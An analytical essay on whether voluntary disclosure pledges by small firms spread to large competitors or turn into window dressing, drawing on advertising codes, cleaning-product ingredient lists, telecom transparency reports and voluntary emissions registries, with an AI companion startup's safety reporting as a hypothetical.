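Studies of how often alcohol ads break industry codes disagree so much that they are probably not measuring the same thing. *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing* (Radoš Krnel, Levičnik and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 studies. In one, Noel and Babor examined 50 Facebook ads from brands that sponsored the 2015 Super Bowl and found that 82 percent broke at least one industry guideline. In another, Kauppila and colleagues checked 1,204 social media posts by alcohol brands in Finland and Sweden and found only seven that broke the industry's codes.

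American brands may have behaved worse, particularly around a big sporting event, but alcohol codes also leave a lot to judgement. Many forbid ads that link drinking with social success, and two careful people can disagree about whether a photograph of friends laughing in a bar does that. A larger figure comes from Australia, where 94 percent of 628 ads broke at least one provision of a code. Health campaigners wrote that code and the industry never agreed to it, so the figure doesn't measure broken promises.

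A simple ban leaves less room for argument than a rule about tone, because few people would need to debate whether a beer company had published an ad. After Lithuania banned alcohol advertising, researchers classed only 1.4 percent of more than 2,000 posts on 110 popular Facebook and Instagram pages as alcohol ads.

A promise to keep children away from alcohol websites is also easy to test, and companies have often failed such tests. All 23 American alcohol brand websites tested turned away a visitor who entered an underage date of birth, but only 22 percent then blocked the visitor from trying again.

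### Whether industry evaluations are kinder

Few studies have directly compared industry-funded evaluations with independent ones, though we might expect the industry-funded ones to find more success. The food review can't be used to test this, because none of its 44 studies declared funding from the food industry. Industry bodies and independent researchers also tend to measure different things. Industry bodies report how quickly they handle complaints and how many advertisers obey, while public health researchers measure how many unhealthy ads children still see.

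Australia is a rare case in which a trade association and researchers both checked the same promise. Eighteen food manufacturers had agreed to advertise only healthy products to children under 12, and their trade association published a report on how well they had complied in 2010. Roberts, Pettigrew and colleagues (2012), in *Compliance with children's television food advertising regulations in Australia*, bought recordings of two months of television ads from that year and checked which ones aired in official children's viewing times.

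| Company | What it told the trade association | Showings found in two months |
|---|---|---|
| Simplot (fish fingers) | Some ads had aired by mistake | 139 |
| Ferrero | No promotion to under-12s | 8 |
| Coca-Cola | No promotion to under-12s | 1 |
| Kraft | No promotion to under-12s | 1 |

Even for a company as large as Coca-Cola, 139 showings are too many to be an occasional mistake. Still, the companies may not have been lying. Broadcasters chose the children's viewing times and did not publish them, and the researchers needed written permission from every broadcaster to see the schedules. A company relying on its own records, or an outsider checking on it, could easily have missed ads shown in those times.

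The legal standards did not prevent breaches either. Roberts and colleagues counted 332 breaches of the voluntary codes and 619 of the legal standards, though a single ad could break several rules at once. The fruit juice company Golden Circle accounted for a quarter of the showings. It had not signed either voluntary code, but its ads repeatedly broke the legal rules on competitions and popular characters.

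Industry-funded evaluations can produce unflattering results. The ASA, which is funded by the levy, reported that four out of five travel ads by influencers lacked an adequate label. In Australia, by contrast, the companies reported on themselves and chose what to count. Evaluations are therefore probably more trustworthy, whoever pays, when someone other than the firm picks the sample and outsiders can repeat the check.

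### The case for self-regulation

Defenders of self-regulation argue that it is faster and cheaper than government regulation and can cover more. Deloitte Access Economics' *Assessing the benefits of a self-regulatory advertising complaints handling system* (2017) makes this case in the most detail. It compares Australia's industry-funded complaints body with a hypothetical government regulator doing the same job, and bases its estimates partly on an existing regulator's performance.

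It found that the industry body resolved 99.8 percent of complaints within 84 days, while a comparable government regulator resolved about 90 percent within three months. The industry body spent A$1.02 million a year on salaries, and the consultants estimated that a government regulator would spend A$1.42 million. On average, 92 percent of advertisers had complied with the industry body's decisions over the previous decade, or 98 percent excluding one persistent offender.

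Speed matters in advertising because a campaign may be over before a court hears the case. The saving of A$400,000 is small compared with the more than A$12 billion the industry spends each year. Deloitte Access Economics admits that many of its comparisons are inexact, and it did not consider whether the codes were any good, which matters because a body can efficiently enforce a weak code. The New Zealand and South African studies suggest that weak codes are often the main problem.

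The argument about breadth is stronger, because advertising codes cover matters that the law mostly does not, such as taste and gender stereotypes, and an industry can extend them to new media without waiting for legislation. The ASA and CAP also gave 596,039 pieces of advice and training in 2025, mostly through online guidance. The ASA increased the share of its resources spent on looking for problems before anyone complained from 5 percent in 2012 to 45 percent by the end of 2025.

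This work depends on a levy that companies pay when they buy advertising space. The ASA warned in 2020 that the move of advertising budgets online challenged this funding model. Its chief executive, Guy Parker, was still calling for a solution in the 2025 annual report.

### Safety claims by one small firm

Standards bodies check what companies claim, so they could make a lone firm's safety pledge more believable. Suppose a British startup advertises that its AI companion gives a harmful reply in fewer than one in 500 conversations about suicide. The Advertising Standards Authority could ask for evidence and publish a ruling if the company had none. A technical report that the company keeps separate from its marketing might fall outside the rules.

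The same system does little to make competitors disclose. If a larger company advertises its chatbot without mentioning safety, the ASA has no safety claim to check. The startup therefore pays to collect the figures and also takes on a risk that its silent competitors avoid.

The startup would have more influence if a competitor advertised its chatbot as "safe". The startup could complain to the ASA and question the evidence for that claim, using its own figures to help show what good evidence looks like. But the competitor could satisfy the ASA by deleting the claim, which is much easier than measuring how often its chatbot gives harmful replies.

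## Have small firms' disclosures spread in other industries?

Large firms have sometimes adopted a disclosure that a small competitor made first, but usually years later, in a weaker form, and after campaigners, investors or politicians had pressed them for it. Ingredient lists for American cleaning products are the most encouraging case. At least one large company seems to have published its lists in response to smaller rivals, and California eventually required them by law. In a better-known case, a tiny phone company reported on government demands for customer data before Verizon and AT&T did, but both had already promised to publish their own reports.

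### Ingredients in cleaning products

US law requires manufacturers to list the ingredients in shampoo, but no federal law requires them to list most ingredients in floor cleaner. Seventh Generation, a household products company in Vermont, began publishing full ingredient lists on its website in 2002. Growth figures in a Seventh Generation press kit (2019) imply that its 2002 sales were roughly $20 million.

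It is less clear when the company began printing the lists on its bottles. According to the press kit, it was the first in its trade to print ingredients on labels, and did so in the same year that it became a B Corporation, a certification for socially responsible companies. Another page on the Seventh Generation website dates the certification to 2008 and claims only that the company was "one of the first" to label. But Kowitt (2016), in *The Dirty Secret About Cleaning Products*, reported that it had labelled its goods for at least a dozen years, which would mean since 2004 or earlier.

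Clorox, best known for its bleach, was the first large company to follow. In January 2008 it listed the active ingredients of its Green Works range on a website, according to *Clorox comes clean* (Carpenter, 2011). It did the same for its traditional products in 2009, and in February 2011 it announced that it would disclose every ingredient in all of its roughly 200 products.

Clorox began disclosing ingredients with Green Works, its line of natural cleaners, which competed directly with Seventh Generation. This was the one part of its business where a competitor already disclosed them, and Clorox only later extended the practice to bleach and Pine-Sol. No campaigner had threatened it with a lawsuit when it began. The choice of product and the timing are the best evidence in the case that a large company was responding to a small one, although Clorox may simply have thought that people who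 buy natural cleaners care more about ingredients. Seventh Generation was small only in the cleaning market as a whole. By 2005 it called itself the leading American seller of natural household products, so it was an established competitor in the niche Clorox was entering.

Seventh Generation also belonged to the Soap and Detergent Association, the trade body of the large manufacturers. Dave Rapaport, a director at the company, writes in *Case study* that Seventh Generation had long pushed the association to act on ingredients. In late 2008 the association and other trade bodies announced a voluntary code that gave companies until January 2010 to list their ingredients in order of quantity, down to those making up 1 percent of the product. Twelve of about 30 companies had signed up when Rapaport wrote, including Procter & Gamble, SC Johnson and Clorox. Most chose to publish the lists on websites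 rather than on labels, and the code did not cover dyes, fragrances or preservatives.

Besides Seventh Generation's lobbying, these companies faced legal pressure. A New York law of 1976 required makers of household cleaners to report their ingredients to the state, but in more than thirty years no company had filed a report. In the autumn of 2008 the environmental law firm Earthjustice wrote to more than a dozen companies asking them to obey the law. The maker of Simple Green and several others complied. On 17 February 2009, according to Earthjustice's *Manufacturers Flout Law, Refuse to Disclose Toxics in Household Cleaners*, campaigners sued Procter & Gamble, Colgate-Palmolive, Church & Dwight and Reckitt Benckiser, which had refused or ignored the request.

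SC Johnson, which makes Windex and Glade, had received one of the letters and started talks. On 12 March 2009 it announced that by January 2012 it would disclose all its ingredients online, by telephone and on labels. SC Johnson (2009) presented this as a voluntary step that answered customers' questions and went beyond regulation. According to Earthjustice's *Household Cleaner Product Giant SC Johnson Will Disclose Chemical Ingredients*, the company had learned the previous autumn that it was breaking the law, and the lawsuit was part of the reason it decided to disclose. Neither account mentions Seventh Generation.

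SC Johnson estimated that its programme would inform 99 million American households, far more than a company of Seventh Generation's size could reach. But the large companies' lists were less useful, because someone allergic to a particular scent still could not tell which products to avoid. Paula (2011), in *Websites Reveal Chemicals in Major Cleaning Products*, noted that Clorox listed more than 1,200 fragrance ingredients that might be in its products without saying which product contained which. SC Johnson had not yet added its fragrance information.

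### From a voluntary code to a California law

The industry soon used its code to argue against legislation. In 2009, two members of Congress proposed a federal labelling law, which Congress did not pass. The trade association's director of government affairs told Happi (2009), a trade magazine, that a law was unnecessary because the industry was already providing the information.

Seventh Generation lobbied for a law instead. In January 2016 its chief executive, John Replogle, spoke at a rally in Sacramento for a California bill that would have required companies to list ingredients on labels and websites. That bill failed, and its successor in 2017 was the state's third attempt in seven years, according to Reed Smith's *Introduction to SB 258* (2017). In June 2017 Breast Cancer Prevention Partners (2017) sent legislators a letter of support signed by Seventh Generation and two other small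 brands, Beautycounter and Meliora, but by none of the industry's largest companies.

By September most of the large manufacturers had moved to supporting the bill. Procter & Gamble and Reckitt Benckiser, two of the four companies that campaigners had sued in 2009, backed the final version, as did SC Johnson and the Consumer Specialty Products Association, another trade body. The Honest Company, a small brand that had lobbied for the bill, says that many of the largest brands had opposed disclosure in the past. The governor signed the bill on 15 October 2017. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *California Governor Brown Signs Cleaning Product Right to Know Act of 2017* (2017), manufacturers had to publish ingredients online from January 2020 and on labels from January 2021.

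The large companies obtained protection for some trade secrets in exchange. They also had reasons to want a single rule they had helped write. New York was preparing stricter requirements, and Target, one of America's largest retailers, began requiring ingredient disclosure the same year. In CSPA's *Joint Statement on California SB 258* (2017), the trade association's president hoped the bill would serve as a model for other states and major retailers.

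Seventh Generation takes some credit in its press kit for both the law and Target's decision. It probably did help, since it argued for disclosure inside the trade association, and its sales doubled to $250 million in the five years to 2015, so opponents could hardly argue that printing ingredients would ruin a business. But by then it was no longer very small, and Unilever bought it in 2016, a year before the law passed.

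The law came fifteen years after the company's first online lists. Even then, NRDC's *In California, Cleaning Product Companies to Come Clean on Ingredients* (2017) predicted that many firms would keep their ingredients secret unless legislators forced them to disclose. Georges (2022), writing in a trade magazine, says that products on the shelves now comply, but infers this from the deadlines having passed and cites no survey.

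### New York's programme collapses

After the campaigners' lawsuit, New York's environmental department designed a programme to enforce the 1976 law. Lawyers expected the programme to cover many more chemicals than California's law. Two trade associations, the Household & Commercial Products Association and the American Cleaning Institute (formerly the Soap and Detergent Association), sued in October 2018. The first had praised the California law a year earlier, under its previous name.

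A New York court struck the programme down on 27 August 2019 (Bergeson and Burchi, 2019). It ruled that the department had not followed the state's rulemaking procedures, according to HCPA's *Judge Invalidates NYSDEC Household Cleansing Product Information Disclosure Program* (2019). The ruling did not settle whether companies should have to disclose their ingredients.

The associations had supported disclosure when they could negotiate its terms, and went to court when a regulator asked for more. When a small firm's practice spreads through such a compromise, the negotiated terms may become the limit on what other firms disclose. Several companies filed reports in New York when Earthjustice first asked, but campaigners had to sue four others that did not follow their example.

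### CREDO's thirteen-day lead

In telecommunications, a transparency report is a company's regular account of how often governments demand its customers' data. CREDO Mobile, a left-leaning American phone company with about 125,000 subscribers, published one on 9 January 2014. Access Now's *CREDO steals telcos’ thunder with new transparency report* (2014) called it the first from any telecommunications company in the world. Verizon, which had more than 101 million retail wireless connections, published its own thirteen days later, and AT&T followed in February. Judging by the dates alone, CREDO seems to have shamed the two much larger companies into publishing.

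| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Google begins publishing transparency reports |
| April 2012 | Sonic.net, a small Californian internet provider, publishes one |
| June 2013 | First leaks by Edward Snowden on American surveillance |
| 20 November 2013 | Investors announce proposals asking Verizon and AT&T for reports |
| 19 December 2013 | Verizon promises a report, and AT&T makes the same promise within 24 hours |
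| 9 January 2014 | CREDO publishes |
| 22 January 2014 | Verizon publishes |
| 18 February 2014 | AT&T publishes |
| July 2015 | T-Mobile US publishes |

Three weeks before CREDO published its transparency report, Verizon and AT&T had promised to publish their own. The Hill mentioned both promises in its article on CREDO's report. Unless the two companies knew of CREDO's plans in advance, its report cannot have caused their decision.

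The phone companies were also under other strong pressures. Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, had revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls. Trillium's *Shareholders Ask Verizon and AT&T to Report on Government Requests* (2013) pointed out that Google, Facebook, Apple and other internet companies were already publishing figures on government requests. Trillium, an investment firm, and New York State's pension fund led proposals for the phone companies to do the same. Verizon resisted at first, and on 12 December Reuters reported that it might refuse to let shareholders vote on the matter, according to Trillium's *Verizon Takes Hard Line on Surveillance Vote* (2013). Verizon gave in a week later.

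Politicians had also been asking for the data. Senator Markey's office (2013) attributed Verizon's promise to his two-year investigation, which had already obtained many of the figures from phone companies, and said he would soon introduce legislation. In its announcement, Verizon claimed that it had released most of the data over the previous two years.

T-Mobile faced the same public anger as Verizon and AT&T and had the same example from CREDO, but the November shareholder proposals named only the other two. Verizon and AT&T published their reports within three months of the proposals. T-Mobile's first report came out about 18 months after CREDO's, according to Meyer (2015), in *T-Mobile US wiretap requests surge in 2014*. The comparison is rough, since T-Mobile was smaller and might have been slower anyway, but it suggests that a shareholder vote worried executives more than a small competitor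 did.

CREDO may still have made delay more embarrassing for Verizon and AT&T. CREDO Mobile's *Transparency is a core value for CREDO* (2016) quotes a Washington Post passage that contrasted CREDO's report with the two companies' silence. But there is no sign that either company would otherwise have missed its deadline.

One company's number also means little on its own. CREDO received 16 requests in 2013, or about 13 for every 100,000 subscribers. Verizon received more than 320,000, according to PBS, or about 317 for every 100,000 wireless connections, though that count includes requests about its other services. Once both had published, customers could at least ask why the rates differed so much. Police may have had less interest in CREDO's customers, or the two companies may have counted differently.

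In 2014, TekSavvy, a small Canadian internet provider, published its figures on government requests for user data the evening before Rogers, one of the country's largest telecommunications companies, published its own. Rogers must have started preparing its report before TekSavvy's came out, so both were probably responding to the same public concern. TekSavvy disclosed more. It reported receiving 52 requests over two years and answering 17, whereas Rogers reported 174,917 requests in one year but not how many it had answered, according to Vice's *Canada’s ISPs Are Finally Revealing How Often the Government Requests User Data*.

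### Two promises from Sonic.net

Sonic.net published its first transparency report 21 months before any of the large phone companies did. North Bay Business Journal (2012) reported that Sonic.net received 13 court orders from law enforcement and nine civil subpoenas in 2011. Sonic.net also promised to warn customers when someone demanded their data, unless an order in a criminal case required secrecy. In civil lawsuits, it would wait two weeks before handing anything over so that the customer had time to object.

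Larger internet companies had already taken up both practices: Google had published figures, and Twitter had promised to warn its users. But Sonic.net gave campaigners an example of an internet provider that did both. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, graded companies each year on their response to government demands. In *When the Government Comes Knocking, Who Has Your Back?* (2012), Hofmann, Reitman and Cohn gave Sonic.net the only perfect score among 18 companies, and gave Verizon no stars. They explained that EFF had begun the ratings to recognise practices that at least one provider had already adopted, so a single firm's example was enough for EFF to mark down the others.

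A year later EFF was promoting another small provider, XMission in Utah, which published individual requests and its response to each. EFF had unsuccessfully asked the large providers to do the same. EFF lawyer Nate Cardozo told Common Dreams (2013) that large providers should use XMission's report as a model, though Google would need a different format because of its size. That exception was reasonable, because a company with 16 requests a year can describe each one, while Verizon would have had to describe almost 900 a day.

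The large phone companies eventually published totals, as Sonic.net had done, but they have been much slower to warn customers about surveillance. In May 2025, according to Senator Wyden's office (2025), AT&T and Verizon gave notice of surveillance only on lines that the Senate paid for, while T-Mobile had extended notice to senators' campaign and personal phones. Three other carriers, Google Fi Wireless, U.S. Mobile and Cape, had policies of telling every customer whenever the law allowed. U.S. Mobile and Cape adopted theirs after Wyden's office approached them, according to Common Dreams.

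Only one customer sees each of these warnings, so they don't meet the definition of a transparency pledge. They are still a useful comparison because the same scandal and many of the same campaigners were involved. After 13 years, the largest phone companies had adopted only one of Sonic.net's two practices.

The work involved probably explains part of the difference. A team can compile two reports a year, but warning customers means contacting each affected customer and sometimes giving them time to go to court. Warnings may also annoy the police. And the investors who put the most pressure on Verizon in 2013 had asked mainly for numbers. They withdrew their proposal once the company supplied those, as Trillium's *Investors Withdraw Verizon Shareholder Proposal on Government Surveillance Programs* records.

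### Did any of these practices become a norm?

Publishing ingredients and publishing totals of government requests can reasonably be called norms, but warning customers cannot. This judgment is based on how widely firms have adopted each practice, the consequences for firms that stay silent, and whether the practice would continue without the firm that started it.

| | Ingredients in cleaning products | Totals of government data requests | Warning customers about requests |
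|---|---|---|---|
| Early small firm | Seventh Generation, online in 2002 | Sonic.net in 2012, CREDO in 2014 | Sonic.net, by 2012 |
| Large firms that followed | Clorox in 2008 and 2011, SC Johnson from 2009 | Verizon and AT&T in 2014, T-Mobile in 2015 | None of the three largest phone companies by May 2025 |
| Time from first small firm to first large follower | About 6 years | 21 months, but Google had started in 2010 | More than 13 years so far |
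| Other pressure | New York lawsuit, proposed laws, Target | Snowden, investors, Senate inquiry, EFF ratings | EFF ratings, Senator Wyden |
| Fixed by law? | Yes, in California | No | No |
| Adoption | 12 of about 30 firms joined the 2008 code, and the law now covers products sold in California | The three largest American phone companies | A few small carriers and Google Fi |
| Cost of silence | Legal action, later exclusion from Target | Hostile shareholder proposals, bad ratings | Bad ratings, and a senator advising colleagues to switch |
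| Would it survive the small pioneer? | Yes, because of the law | Yes, though some reports have shrunk | Little to survive among large firms |

The survival test is hard to apply to cleaning products because the law now requires companies to disclose ingredients. By 2017 Clorox and SC Johnson had been disclosing theirs for years and did not depend on Seventh Generation's example, but nothing showed whether they would have continued without the threat of legislation.

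Transparency reports are a better test because they remain voluntary. The number of technology companies publishing them rose from two in 2012 to 71 in 2020, according to *Mixed traditions*, an academic study that relies on an index kept by Access Now, a digital rights group. The starting figure is too low, since EFF named five in 2012 alone, but the growth was real, and it came in bursts. Access Now links one surge to the Snowden leaks and another to the Brexit vote and the election of Donald Trump. These events drove the spread more than any pioneering firm did.

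The practice has since weakened. Access Now's *Going dark* reported that companies were releasing fewer reports with less data, and its *Transparency Reporting Index 2025* (2025) revised the index to cover voluntary reporting as it now stands. Access Now currently says that more companies are publishing reports while others are pulling back. In its 2026 assessment of twelve large telecommunications companies, Ranking Digital Rights found that even Telefónica, the highest ranked, had become slightly less transparent since 2022. Solis, writing for the same organisation, found that all twelve disclosed something about how they handle government orders to shut down networks, but that their transparency on the subject had worsened overall.

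A count of firms that publish a report would not show this kind of decline, or how much large firms left out when they first copied small ones. Clorox began with active ingredients only, the industry code left out fragrances, and Rogers left out how often it had complied. If a small firm publishes ten figures and a large one later publishes the three least awkward, a researcher can record this as a success for the small firm, even though customers have received much less information than that suggests.

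### Why successes are easier to find than failures

These cases are on record because the disclosures had some effect, or seemed to, so generalizing from them risks survivorship bias. A small firm that published its safety data for three years, persuaded nobody and closed would leave little behind except a dead website, and nobody would have a reason to write its history.

The surviving accounts often come from the firms themselves. Seventh Generation's timeline lists the laws it helped pass but omits the California bills that failed. In 2016, CREDO wrote that other phone companies had only recently begun to address privacy, although Verizon had been publishing reports for more than two years.

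Small firms' early disclosures can also be overlooked almost immediately. The day Verizon's report came out, Rosenzweig (2014) wrote in *Verizon Transparency Reports*, on the national security site Lawfare, that earlier reports had come from cloud companies such as Google and Facebook. But CREDO had published a report 13 days earlier, and the internet provider Sonic.net almost two years earlier. If a specialist could overlook them then, a historian working from news coverage will probably miss many more.

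A fair sample would begin with a list of small firms that made a pledge, compiled before anyone knew which ones competitors had followed. EFF's ratings would not work as this list because Sonic.net and SpiderOak, a small storage company, had asked to be included. A researcher might instead search archived company websites or trade magazines for every pledge made in certain industries between two dates. The researcher would also have to decide in advance what counts as following another firm. Otherwise, they could count Clorox's partial list of 2008 as imitation or not, depending on the conclusion they wanted.

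The sample would also need similar industries in which no small firm made a pledge. Suppose a large firm starts disclosing within five years in 12 of 100 industries where a small firm made a pledge, and in 10 of 100 similar industries where none did. All 12 could be presented as success stories, but the pledges would have made a difference in only about two of them.

Researchers would then have to date the large firms' decisions as well as their publications. CREDO published its report 13 days before Verizon did, but Verizon had publicly promised its own three weeks before CREDO's came out. Internal emails, board papers or letters to investors would be better evidence, because they might show whether executives had discussed the small firm. Such records seldom become public unless a company ends up in court.

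## When does a pledge become window dressing?

A pledge tends to become window dressing when the firm picks the figures it reports, outsiders cannot check them against another source, and the firm faces no consequences for breaking its promise. It is less clear whether outside audits and threats of punishment prevent this. Most of the evidence comes from American environmental programmes of the 1990s, in which large companies promised to cut pollution and usually reported on themselves.

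Scholars use the term "symbolic adoption" for window dressing, in which a firm adopts a pledge or code without making the change in conduct it implies. A firm can do this without lying or breaking its word.

### How a pledge loses its content

A pledge most easily becomes window dressing when it is vague. Nobody can show that a startup has broken a promise to "be open about safety." Even a specific request can get a vague answer. The Carbon Disclosure Project sends companies a questionnaire about their greenhouse gas emissions on behalf of large investors. Stanny (2013), in *Voluntary disclosures of emissions by US firms*, studied the replies of America's 500 largest listed companies from 2006 to 2008. More of them answered each year, but many answered without giving their emissions or explaining how they had calculated them.

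A firm can also publish precise figures but choose only the flattering ones. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad, so that the company looks better than it deserves. They cite the cruise company Royal Caribbean, which promoted its advanced wastewater treatment although only three of its 26 ships had it. Those three sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

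Sometimes a firm's report is accurate but has no effect on its work. Sociologists call this decoupling. An AI companion startup might hire someone to write its quarterly safety report, which the engineers never read. The startup would be keeping its transparency pledge, but readers would be wrong to take the report as a sign that the chatbot was getting safer.

Some firms sign late because they want the label. A firm can also quietly change the definitions behind its figures. Suppose a startup counts a response as bad if its chatbot fails to mention a crisis line in its first reply to a suicidal user, and reports a rate of 8 percent. The next quarter it counts only conversations in which the chatbot never mentions a crisis line, and reports 3 percent. Unless the startup points out the change and recalculates the old figure, readers will see an improvement that did not happen.

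### Power companies with two sets of figures

A 1992 US law created a voluntary registry where companies could report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions to the Department of Energy. Power companies also had to give a federal regulator detailed records of the fuel they burned, which researchers could use to calculate their actual emissions.

Kim and Lyon's *Strategic environmental disclosure* (2011) found that companies in the registry, as a group, reported reductions while their emissions rose, and that emissions fell among companies outside it. According to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), which describes an earlier version of the study, emissions had actually risen in 323 of the 550 reports the researchers analysed.

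The rules made selective reporting easy because a company could report on individual projects instead of the whole business. Suppose it refits one of its ten power stations and saves 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while growing demand adds 200,000 tonnes at the other nine. It could report a reduction of 50,000 tonnes although its total had risen by 150,000. It could also choose whether to compare its emissions with those of any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or an estimate of what it would have emitted without its efforts.

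These companies were larger and faced growing demand, so their emissions might have risen even if they had not taken part. Kim and Lyon found that participation had no significant effect on emissions per unit of electricity.

The Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006) followed four years of consultation and closed the main loophole by requiring companywide figures. In May 2025 the department proposed dropping the registry's requirements for certification and independent verification. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes climate regulation, supported the proposal, arguing that the rules would give a future Congress a ready-made system for trading emissions credits (Lewis 2025, *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*). Opponents of a law may therefore have a reason to keep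 voluntary figures unreliable, or at least little reason to improve them.

Companies' answers to investors' questionnaires have had similar problems. Stanny (2018), in *Reliability and Comparability of GHG Disclosures to the CDP*, compared the emissions that the largest emitters among American utilities reported to the Carbon Disclosure Project with those they had to report by law. The voluntary figures should have been larger because they covered more sources, but for some companies they were smaller. Some of the gaps may have been innocent, because companies had drawn the boundaries of their business differently and used different methods.

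Researchers could catch these discrepancies only because a law required companies to disclose the underlying data. No such data exist for most things a small firm might pledge to publish, such as how often its chatbot gives harmful replies.

Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou looked for a similar pattern across 4,750 listed companies from 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. In a blog post for the London School of Economics (2016), they describe selective disclosure as publishing many minor environmental indicators but not the ones that matter most. As a simplified example, a company that tracks ten pollutants could look 80 percent transparent by publishing eight that together cause only a tenth of its environmental damage.

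Some companies disclose selectively, reporting their milder environmental harms and leaving out the worse ones. "Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure: A Global Study of Greenwashing" found that listed companies were less likely to do this if campaigners and other outsiders watched them closely and if their home countries had absorbed global expectations of openness. The most damaging companies in such countries were particularly unlikely to disclose selectively. Listed companies attract far more attention than startups, so these findings offer little reassurance about a small firm that almost nobody watches.

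### Why auditing can silence a firm

If campaigners punish selective reports, firms can respond by publishing everything or nothing. Lyon and Maxwell built a model to predict which firms would choose each response.

In the model, a firm has two activities, each of which may turn out well or badly. Suppose a good outcome adds 100 to the firm's value and a bad one adds nothing. When it is time to report, the manager has a 50 percent chance of knowing how each activity turned out. The manager can withhold results but cannot lie. If the firm publishes one good outcome and nothing about the other, a campaigner investigates. If the campaigner finds a bad outcome that the manager knew about, the firm pays a penalty.

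Firms with only good news publish it, and firms with only bad news keep quiet. The difficult case is a manager who knows of one good outcome and one bad one. Applying the model to two firms, one whose activities turn out well 80 percent of the time and one whose activities turn out well 30 percent of the time, gives these values for each choice:

| What the manager publishes | 80% firm, no penalty | 80% firm, expected penalty of 60 | 30% firm, no penalty | 30% firm, expected penalty of 60 |
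|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the good outcome | 167 | 120 | 118 | 70 |
| Both outcomes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nothing | 133 | 127 | 35 | 35 |

The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Investors also adjust to what they expect firms to do, so the first row does not fall by exactly 60.

Without a penalty, both firms publish only the good outcome. With a penalty, the worse firm publishes both outcomes and the better firm goes silent. Investors already expect the better firm to do well, so announcing a success helps it little and admitting a failure hurts it a lot. Its silence is also plausible, because the manager might not know the results yet.

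Lyon and Maxwell show that a higher expected penalty always reduces selective reporting. It makes firms with poor prospects and good information more likely to publish everything, and firms with good prospects and poor information more likely to publish nothing. The public can therefore end up knowing less about the safest firms.

Better measurement reduces the problem, because a manager who nearly always knows the results cannot plausibly claim not to know them. If the penalty were high enough to rule out selective reports, the better firm in the example would publish both outcomes once its manager had more than a 75 percent chance of knowing each result. But managers in the model have no reason to improve their measurements, since better measurement would remove their excuse for silence. Lyon and Maxwell cite research that found many American firms declined to adopt the environmental standard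 ISO 14001 because they wanted to limit public access to internal information.

The model also helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether cleaner firms disclose more. Cleaner firms have more purely good news to publish but are more likely to keep quiet about a mixed record, so the amount a firm discloses is a poor guide to its performance.

There is some evidence that campaigners punish hypocrisy more than silence. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award for greenwash, while Exxon, which had been much more openly sceptical about climate change, attracted less of their attention.

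Scrutiny can also increase disclosure, as the model predicts for firms with poor prospects. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, major oil companies doubled, on average, the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports. But they could have filled the added space with good news.

The model leaves out penalties for the harm itself. If a chatbot's replies contribute to a death, its maker may face a lawsuit whether or not it published a safety report. Fear of lawsuits could encourage the firm to find problems early or discourage it from writing them down.

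### Companies that joined early and late

In 1994 the Department of Energy and the trade associations of America's electric companies set up Climate Challenge, partly to show that a law on greenhouse gases was unnecessary. Each company set its own target for 2000 and reported its progress every year. The department reviewed the reports, but missing a target brought no penalty and a company could leave at any time.

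Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large utilities. Sixty-two had joined the voluntary agreement by a March 1995 ceremony attended by Vice President Al Gore, 21 joined between the end of that year and 1998, and 49 never joined. The researchers first estimated how likely each utility was to join early or late, given its size, its state's politics and similar factors. They then used those estimates to explain how much carbon dioxide each utility emitted per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

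Companies in the programme did no better overall than those that stayed out. Early joiners emitted significantly less than non-members, but late joiners' emissions did not differ significantly from those of non-members. Late joiners had also spent less on air pollution controls beforehand than either of the other groups.

The size of the early joiners' advantage is doubtful. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put it at 14.1 percent, but in their worked example a company goes from 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour to 0.204, a fall of 70 percent. They also modeled the level of each company's emissions, not the change, so early joiners may have been cleaner from the start. With only 21 late joiners, they could have missed a modest improvement in that group.

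Late joiners had reasons to want the label. Nine months after the ceremony, the Council on Economic Priorities, a non-profit, listed Virginia Power among the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. By October 1996 the department was announcing that participants had promised nearly half of the cuts that the United States had pledged internationally. A company that joined after that could share the credit and might reasonably think that nobody would notice if it did not contribute.

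Researchers have found a similar difference among hospitals. Those that adopted a fashionable quality management system early wanted to become more efficient, while later adopters wanted to look respectable.

Canada's voluntary climate registry showed the opposite pattern. *Firm strategy and the Canadian Voluntary Climate Challenge and Registry (VCR)* (2007) reports that in later years more companies took part, they returned more often, and their action plans were better. The paper attributes this to a growing fear of regulation. Better plans do not show that emissions fell, but the case suggests that late joiners make less effort only if they face less pressure.

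A small firm that pledges alone is by definition an early joiner, but that is little evidence of whether it will keep its promise. The early joiners in Climate Challenge were large, visible companies with close links to their trade association, and Delmas and Montes-Sancho advise caution in applying their results to smaller firms. The findings are more useful for judging the competitors that copy a small firm. If they join only after customers or campaigners have begun to expect a pledge, they may want the reputation without the expense, and the small firm has no way to expel them.

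### Toxic chemicals, ski resorts and certified factories

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals to 33 percent below 1988 levels by 1992 and 50 percent below by 1995. Researchers still disagree about whether this 33/50 programme reduced pollution. Khanna and Damon (1999) and several later papers found that it did, but Gamper-Rabindran (2006) and two papers by Vidovic and Khanna found no such benefit.

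Whether a pledge is window dressing depends largely on what would have happened without it. A company whose releases were already falling by 10 percent a year would have cut them by 52 percent between 1988 and 1995, meeting the programme's final target without doing anything new. Vidovic and colleagues, two of whom had taken part in the dispute, warn against crediting voluntary programmes with such reductions. The Toxics Release Inventory made companies' releases public, so reductions were hard to fake, but even accurate public data could not settle whether the pledge had caused them.

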